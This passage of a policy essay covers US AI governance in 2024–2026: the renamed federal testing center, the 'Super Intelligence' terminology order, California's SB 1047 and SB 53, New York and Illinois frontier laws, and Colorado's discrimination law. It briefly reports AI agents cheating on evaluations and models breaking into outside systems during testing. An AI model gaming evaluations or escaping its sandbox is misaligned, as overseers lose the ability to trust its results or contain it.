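But the mandate also changed in substance. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for foreign influence and hidden backdoors, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That last duty gives a testing body a stake in disputes over laws such as the EU AI Act.

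The center's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It does not mention bias or loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" could exclude research on the dangers of future systems. In practice the center has interpreted the mandate less strictly. Its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Under its newest name, it has published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, the stage at which models broke into outside systems in 2026.

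The change from CAISI to CAISSI in autumn 2026 was mostly a change of label. The new mandate closely follows the wording of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center's work also continued. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had made with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). On November 24, the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more a model helps someone with a task than existing tools do. When the British institute still had "safety" in its name, it planned similar studies of how much AI would help people do harm.

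The center's independence and openness changed more than its subject matter. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the center's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The center hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next director resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. According to two former officials, the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

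Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar report by The Information, a technology news site, about a plan to move three senior officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money and influence. Both are possible, but outsiders cannot judge whether findings have been softened unless the center publishes them.

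### "Super Intelligence" as the official word for AI

The center's latest name follows from a presidential order on terminology. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump complained that nothing about the technology was artificial and called it "pure genius." He polled followers on alternatives in September 2026 and announced the choice at the United Nations three days later.

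The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" and not to "acknowledge" the term "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The order was signed on September 29, the same day as the voluntary accord with AI companies. On November 13, with every flight in the country grounded, the homeland security secretary replied "We call it 'SI' around here" when a reporter asked whether AI was to blame.

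The order did not change which systems the law covers. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the new term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. But the order also instructs the president's science adviser to propose a new definition to Congress. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline as 60 days. If Congress adopted a different definition, federal law could cover different systems.

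*Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label "super intelligence" as part of an effort to "shift the narrative", while Hendrix connects it to the president's wish to appear dominant. The term makes both sides' arguments harder to state. In official language, a safety advocate's proposal to ban superintelligence would now appear to ban all AI. A program that ranks job applications also counts as super intelligence, which is the kind of inflated description that Gebru and colleagues criticized the pause letter for using.

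### A safety report that included bias

The broad meaning of "safety" lasted longer in the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute has provided staff support. The first full edition, in January 2025, classed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, alongside unreliable output. It also covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, privacy, copyright, jobs and the environment.

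Kyle cited this edition in Munich, two weeks after its publication, as a reason to take loss of control seriously. The same report could have supported keeping bias in the institute's remit, since it covered both subjects. Its breadth shows that the word "safety" did not force governments to choose between them. However, reviewing research on an extra subject costs much less than hiring a team to test for it. Even the report gave bias less room in 2026, when it narrowed its scope to emerging risks from the most capable systems.

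### Whether "security" displaced both framings

The Independent reported that experts were concerned Britain was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". A stronger version of this view is that governments discarded both safety and ethics in favor of defense and competition with China. The American center's duties to work with industry and against foreign regulation support this interpretation. So does the title of a June 2026 presidential order, which pairs "innovation" with "security" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

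Both sides lost ground, but AI ethics lost more. Security agencies and safety researchers both want to know whether a model can help build a weapon or attack a network, so governments could keep funding these tests under a different name. Britain also kept loss of control in its institute's remit. Work on bias has no comparable support in defence ministries, and by 2025 it had become tied to a partisan argument about censorship. Kyle's announcement mentioned bias and freedom of speech in the same sentence, although checking whether a model marks down women's job applications has little to do with restricting speech.

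This is better evidence for the distraction argument than public opinion is, because officials explicitly chose which risks a public body would study. It does not show that talk of extinction caused the choice. In the United States, the new administration's opposition to work on discrimination is enough to explain it, and a joint campaign by safety and ethics groups would probably have failed. The British case is less clear. The Labour government still had programs on bias, and it might have agreed to keep a small team on bias at the government's institute if safety researchers had joined the Ada Lovelace Institute in asking for one.

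Even supporters of the safety framing gained evidence from the institutes but no rules. Kyle assured companies in Munich that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access", and the American center's agreements with developers remain voluntary.

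## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

The federal institute tests models by agreement with the companies, but three American states have passed binding laws for developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047 that would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. In 2026 California also passed laws on children's chatbots and automated firing.

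### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. This was ten times the EU AI Act's computing threshold. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described such models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harm":

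- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that, without human direction, did something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it
- other threats to public safety of similar severity

In the version the committee analyzed, a developer would have gone through these steps:

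1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to specify the tests it would run and the conditions for a shutdown.
2. Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. From 2028 it also needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.
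3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it commercially.
4. After release, it had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state's attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A court could order a model's shutdown if it had caused harm or threatened to do so imminently. Companies that rent out computing power had to identify customers training such models and be able to cut them off. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers.

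Wiener accepted late amendments that, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, removed the proposed state agency for frontier models and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

SB 1047 addressed the safety side's concerns almost exclusively. The committee's analysis begins with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction, but the bill dealt only with the most extreme of these.

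### Supporters and opponents

| Group | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (co-sponsor), The Future Society | |
| Youth and economic justice groups | Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action (co-sponsors) | |
| Unions | Several labor organizations | |
| AI researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, a group of academics mostly from the University of California |
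| Open-source developers | | Many, who feared having to answer for copies they did not control |
| Companies | Anthropic and Elon Musk, cautiously | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Trade associations | | California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet, Chamber of Progress |
| Members of Congress | | Zoe Lofgren, Nancy Pelosi |

The bill's supporters were more varied than its contents would suggest. One co-sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Another, Encode Justice, began in 2020 as a campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Such scores are a typical concern of the ethics side. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* also lists "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" as supporters.

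Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI feared the bill would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support. OpenAI's position counts against the view that companies warn of extinction to obtain rules of this kind, since Altman had signed the one-sentence statement. It fits the narrower prediction that companies that issue such warnings will still resist outside power over their models.

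Trade associations called for national rules instead. Their coalition told legislators in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill, and cited many members' voluntary commitments to the White House. Developers of open-source models worried about the shutdown requirement because they cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it. The Assembly committee answered that the requirement applied only to copies a developer still controlled.

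Other critics doubted the danger itself. The academics quoted by CalChamber (2024) thought the bill would damage the economy "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". Ng told KQED that startups would end up paying lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, replied that people could support the bill without believing that an AI might wake up and kill everyone. They might worry, for example, about a cyberattack on a power grid.

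AI ethics researchers' position on SB 1047 is the hardest to determine. Neither committee's summary lists an AI ethics institute among the bill's supporters or opponents. Because such summaries include only a few organizations, this doesn't show that the field was silent, though it suggests that ethics institutes did not lead the campaign for or against the bill. Wang's academic criticism that the bill defined safety too narrowly was not a call for a veto.

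Other opponents made the ethics side's argument. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, complained in a Fortune column that August that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Here the distraction argument became a reason to reject a safety bill. CalChamber publicized Lofgren's opposition, but it was not asking for stricter rules on present harms, and two years later it opposed a bill to stop employers from leaving dismissal decisions to software.

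### Newsom's veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) made two objections to regulating models by their size. First, smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, so it would have imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

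The objection about smaller models implies that the bill covered too little, while the one about basic functions implies that it covered too much. A legislature could address both objections by regulating uses as well as models, as the EU had just done.

Regulating AI by its use is an ethics-side idea that underlies the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which had passed that May. It also appeals to the developers of large models, because it moves much of the legal burden to the employers, banks and hospitals that use them. But someone worried about biased hiring software would want rules for employers and would gain nothing from removing rules for developers, while a developer might be satisfied with the removal alone.

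Newsom could reply that he had acted on present harms too. In his message, he pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. But in October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped businesses from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), he shared the bill author's concerns but found the rules overly broad. Few decisions are more critical to a worker than dismissal, so the veto makes it harder to read his 2024 message as a commitment to regulating AI by use.

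The argument about use also does not apply well to catastrophic risks. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, it can do so through any product built on it, including an app that suggests recipes. The model's developer can test for this, but the recipe company cannot.

Some supporters of the bill thought the stated reasons were a pretext. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he did "not buy for a second" that Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive, and pointed to heavy lobbying. This is a guess about motive, but early in the veto message Newsom did mention that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. He also asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems are developing, while agreeing with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe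 before acting.

A united front would probably not have saved SB 1047. The bill had already passed both houses, so only Newsom was left to persuade. If leading ethics researchers had asked him to sign, he would have found it harder to cite critical decisions as a reason to refuse. But they could not have ended the opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI and senior members of his own party. Overriding the veto required two-thirds of each house, which meant 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

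### SB 53, a law about disclosure

Along with the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state design rules for AI. Their report, published in June 2025, favored transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. Wiener tailored a new bill, SB 53, to win the governor's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

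SB 53 kept the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the focus on catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage these risks, and follow it. The law also kept CalCompute and whistleblower protections.

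SB 53 dropped the power in SB 1047 to keep a dangerous model off the market. If a developer's tests showed that a new model gave useful help to someone building a biological weapon, SB 1047 would have barred its release while an unreasonable risk remained. SB 53 requires the developer to disclose how it deals with such risks, but no state official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 also dropped the duty to build in a shutdown and the rules for companies renting out computing power.

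The remaining duties became milder. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours in every case. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model. Shortly before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030.

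Newsom was the most important person to change sides. CalChamber moved from strong opposition to "opposed unless amended", and Anthropic went from cautiously supporting SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project. Supporters included TechEquity Action, which campaigns on the technology industry's effects on workers and tenants, and Common Sense Media, a children's group. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed. The Senate first passed the bill by 37 votes to 0, and the Assembly passed it by 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature.

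Disclosure was easier to pass than a ban, partly because the largest developers already wrote safety frameworks and publishing them added little burden. Legislators also did not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe was. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quoted the dilemma Bengio had described in the International AI Safety Report: acting early on limited evidence may prove useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Incident reports and published frameworks provide some of the missing evidence, so someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can support disclosure, expecting the reports to show that it is small.

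An incompletely theorized agreement of this kind has drawbacks for both sides. Safety advocates gained information but no way to stop a release. Ethics advocates gained a transparency law that reveals little about the harms they care about most, because the frameworks cover catastrophic risks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the rest of the text close to SB 53. As in California, the legislature had approved a stricter bill than the governor would accept.

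Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws.

| | SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and status | California; vetoed in 2024 | California; in force since January 2026 | New York; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Illinois; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
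| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audit | From 2028 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

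The New York deadline and first fine appear in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the trade publication The Paypers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois fines and dates.

Few companies earn $500 million a year, so the revenue threshold addresses one objection raised against SB 1047, that it would burden startups. But a company with little revenue and plenty of investors' money could train a very capable model and escape most of the duties.

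Illinois added an annual audit requirement. Large developers must retain an independent third party to check their compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as going a significant step further than the other states. California had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 less than a year earlier. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, which a published framework alone cannot prove. But a company can comply fully with a weak framework and still release a dangerous model.

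Illinois also strengthened the internal channels through which employees can report safety concerns, and it reserved AI regulation to the state, so cities such as Chicago cannot add their own rules. The restriction on cities could affect the ethics side more than the safety side, because cities are more likely to regulate hiring software or police cameras than the training of frontier models.

All three laws reflect the safety framing, and none requires a developer to test for discrimination. The largest concessions came from bargaining with governors and industry. In New York and California, those concessions weakened the protection against catastrophe that safety advocates wanted, while ethics advocates had little in the bills to lose. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, later drafted a federal bill that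 would have overridden it.

### California's laws of September 2026

On September 9, 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks on AI. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the state designates independent organizations to assess AI models for safety risks. These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the assessments companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

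Advocates of both framings call for independent audits, so neither law reflects only one of them. SB 813 does not require any company to be assessed, and AB 1405 regulates auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. California has thus prepared an auditing profession before creating much demand for audits, while Illinois created the demand first. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared that California's standards would diverge from national and international ones. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

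The break-ins by AI agents then revived ideas that Newsom had rejected in 2024. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as bringing back parts of the vetoed bill. The resulting recommendations appeared in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

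These proposals go beyond SB 1047, which would have left emergency shutdowns to the courts. The expert advisers included Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office who led its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. People with backgrounds in both traditions could evidently agree on strong powers over frontier models. But in his announcement, Governor Newsom cited dozens of recent incidents as the reason for acting, so they probably mattered more than the advisers' agreement. The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

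Other California laws protect children. On September 10 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to Lau and colleagues, it requires companies that offer companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to maintain protocols for users in crisis, provide parental controls and undergo outside child-safety audits. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) adds that he signed a law that month requiring chatbot operators to assess risks before they launch a product. These laws address present harms, but safety advocates have long proposed the same remedies for frontier models, namely testing before release, incident protocols and independent audits.

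On September 30, his deadline for acting on bills, Newsom signed SB 947, a new version of the No Robo Bosses Act. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and if they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). For example, if a delivery company's software flags a driver for dismissal because of late deliveries, a manager would have to check records such as traffic delays or vehicle faults before acting. The law is less detailed about systems that only influence a manager, and people who must confirm hundreds of automated decisions may come to approve them routinely.

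A companion law, SB 951, requires employers to disclose in advance notices of mass layoffs when AI substantially caused the job losses. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills, and CalChamber opposed them because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Less than a year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with the same central rule on firing. Continued union pressure and growing public worry about jobs may explain his reversal better than any change in relations between safety and ethics advocates.

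The bills Newsom signed on September 30 were unusually varied. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes one law requiring developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps against known or predictable bias, and another requiring gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. The first addresses a central concern of AI ethics, while the second makes it harder for anyone, with or without help from AI, to obtain the ingredients of a biological weapon.

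| Year | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Vetoed SB 1047 | Signed more than a dozen bills on known risks of AI |
| 2025 | Signed SB 53 | Vetoed SB 7 on automated firing; signed a law on companion chatbots |
| 2026 | Signed the gene synthesis law | Signed SB 947, SB 951, Adam's Law and the law on clinical bias; vetoed a bill on AI in mental health care |

Newsom's decisions do not show one kind of law displacing the other. A critic could have cited his 2025 decisions on SB 53 and SB 7 as proof that politicians care more about distant catastrophes than present harms, but his 2024 decisions suggest the opposite. In 2026, despite the alarm about extinction, he approved more protection for workers than in 2025. Some legislators also worked on both kinds of law. McNerney wrote SB 813 and both versions of the No Robo Bosses Act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, had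 chaired the Assembly committee that approved SB 1047, and had her own bill against algorithmic discrimination in 2024.

Cost to employers and developers better explains the vetoes. SB 1047 could have led to a ban on the largest AI companies' products, and SB 7 would have applied to employers across the economy. On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom vetoed several other bills that unions had supported, including one that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI. Both that bill and SB 947 dealt with present harms and had union support, so a dispute between safety and ethics cannot explain why only one became law.

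## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Newsom rejected SB 1047 partly because it ignored how people use AI. Four months earlier, on May 17, 2024, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed a law that focused on how AI is used. SB 24-205 was the first broad US state law on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It addressed algorithmic discrimination, and so covered the ethics side's concerns about as fully as SB 1047 covered the safety side's. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the state had enforced any of the original.

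### What the 2024 law required

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a decision was "consequential" if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, someone obtained education, employment, lending or another financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in it. Software that only ranked job applicants for a manager to consider could therefore count as high-risk.

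Developers of these systems, and the "deployers" who used them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The law presumed that a company had done so if it carried out a list of specific tasks. Suppose a property company with 200 employees bought a program that scored rental applicants on their credit records and past eviction cases. The tasks would have been as follows:

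1. The developer gave the landlord documents describing the training data, the program's known limitations and how the developer had tested it for discrimination.
2. The landlord wrote an impact assessment covering the program's purpose, data and performance, any risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it. The landlord might discover, for example, that the program penalized applicants for eviction cases they had won, and that this lowered Black applicants' scores more often. It had to repeat the assessment every year and after any major change.
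3. Before deciding on an application, the landlord told the applicant that it was using the program and why.
4. If it rejected the applicant, it explained the main reasons, how the score had contributed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct errors, such as an eviction record belonging to someone with the same name, and appeal to a person where that was technically feasible.
5. If the landlord discovered that the program had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

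Notice and appeal help individuals. An applicant who appeals may get a wrong record removed but has no way of knowing how often the program rejects other people like them. An impact assessment can reveal that pattern.

The law had limits even in this form. The landlord did not have to publish its assessment, although the attorney general could demand it. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees could skip the assessment. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

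### A reluctant signature

According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*, the bill grew out of a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers organized by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Its main sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate. It passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7.

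Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, signed the bill "with reservations". The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that could hold back innovation. But the office of the attorney general, Phil Weiser, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

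Business groups continued to object after the bill passed. The Consumer Technology Association was among those that urged Polis to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A week after he signed it, a coalition of trade groups told him in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that most of their concerns remained unaddressed.

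On June 13, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, who wrote the law, promised to revise it. Their open letter (State of Colorado, 2024) proposed to narrow the definition of AI, move duties from small deployers to developers, and replace advance disclosure, the law's central method, with investigations after the fact.

### The failed negotiations of 2025

Rodriguez first tried to revise the law in May 2025, with a bill that would have delayed the most demanding duties until 2027 and exempted more small businesses. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that he asked a committee to shelve it after the Colorado Technology Association refused to support it. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the state's union federation, complained that the industry had been offered "90% of what they wanted" but could not agree internally.

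That day Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three Democratic members of Congress asked the legislature to postpone the law until January 2027. Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, now warned of its "unintended and problematic consequences" in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025).

In August, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a state budget shortfall, and put the AI law on its agenda. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* counted four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. By the evening of August 24, negotiators had a tentative deal. According to the Alamosa Citizen, the deal would have simplified disclosure, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability.

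Liability was the hardest part, and the deal fell apart over it on Monday. If a tenant-screening program discriminates, the landlord can blame the developer for how it built the model, and the developer can blame the landlord for choosing too strict a cutoff score. Rodriguez said that businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had agreed, but that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", The Colorado Sun reported. The Business Software Alliance, which had also opposed California's auditing bills, said the deal "fell short".

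Legislators then simply moved the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The delay passed the House 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3. Nearly all the opponents were Democrats, and several accused their colleagues of giving in to the technology lobby. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 law, withdrew her name from the bill in protest.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

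On April 9, 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It claimed, among other things, that the law violates the rights to free speech and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The company argued that the law would make developers abandon the search for objective truth and promote Colorado's views on matters such as racial justice.

The federal government joined the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups, and by exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity". It predicted that deployers would adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability. Companies might well do this if they feared being sued over any disparity, but the law covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. The diversity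 exemption was also narrower than the department implied. It protected using AI to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and did not mention preferences in choosing among them.

Weiser agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the court approved the arrangement on April 27. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, in May. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said of it, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). Polis signed the bill on May 14.

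The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) changes the rental applicant's position as follows:

| | 2024 law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developer and landlord | None beyond existing anti-discrimination law |
| Impact assessment and yearly review | Required, except for many small landlords | None |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
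| Notice before the decision | Directly to the applicant where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of a rejection | Main reasons, the program's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the program's role; details of the data on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
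| Review by a person | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Fault in a discrimination case | No special rule | Shared according to each company's relative fault |

The replacement law still helps an applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's eviction, though the landlord no longer has to check whether the screening program rejects Black applicants more often. State law still forbids such discrimination, but victims have to discover it before they can sue.

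The replacement is stricter in a few places. The person who reviews a rejection must have training and the authority to overturn it, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the program. Developers and deployers cannot use contracts to pass liability for their own discrimination to each other, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse a program. However, a company that breaks the rules usually gets 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can act, a provision that expires in 2030.

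### What applies in December 2026

Most of the replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. Until then, the duties in the 2024 law, which began on June 30, 2026, formally remain in force, but nobody can enforce them. Only the attorney general has that power, and the court's order of April 27 forbids him to act on any violation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Even after that, he can never act on violations committed in the meantime.

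The order also covers the replacement law. xAI does not have to request the injunction until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules, and the docket showed no request by mid-November. The replacement law will therefore probably take effect without being enforced. xAI may also have to rewrite its complaint, because the replacement law contains neither the duty of care nor the diversity exemption that xAI challenged.

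Businesses are still asking for more time. Weiser published interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules not apply until at least twelve months after final publication. Weiser's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

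### Where the safety organizations were

AI safety organizations seem to have stayed out of the dispute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at the Senate hearing on the replacement bill, none from a group focused on catastrophic risk. Twelve supported the bill, ten asked for amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it. Safety groups may still have lobbied privately, which a witness list would not show.

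Consumer, labor and digital rights groups defended the 2024 law. In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, the state's union federation and Towards Justice, a workers' rights group, jointly warned against delaying or substantially changing it. They accused large technology companies and venture capital groups of having "moved the goalposts", IAPP reported.

By 2026 the law's defenders were divided. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability rights coalition supported the replacement, as did the Colorado Technology Association. Consumer Reports, Towards Justice and the research institute Data & Society wanted amendments. Some groups may have accepted the replacement's notice and appeal provisions because they expected to lose the whole law otherwise.

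Of the events in Colorado, Musk's part in the case best supports the critics' suspicions about extinction warnings. He had cautiously supported SB 1047, and his company xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, but xAI then sued to stop a law on present harms. The lawsuit shows that a developer can support rules on catastrophic risk and still fight rules on discrimination, though one company's conduct is weak evidence about safety organizations, which do not sell AI.

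### Connecticut's identical bill

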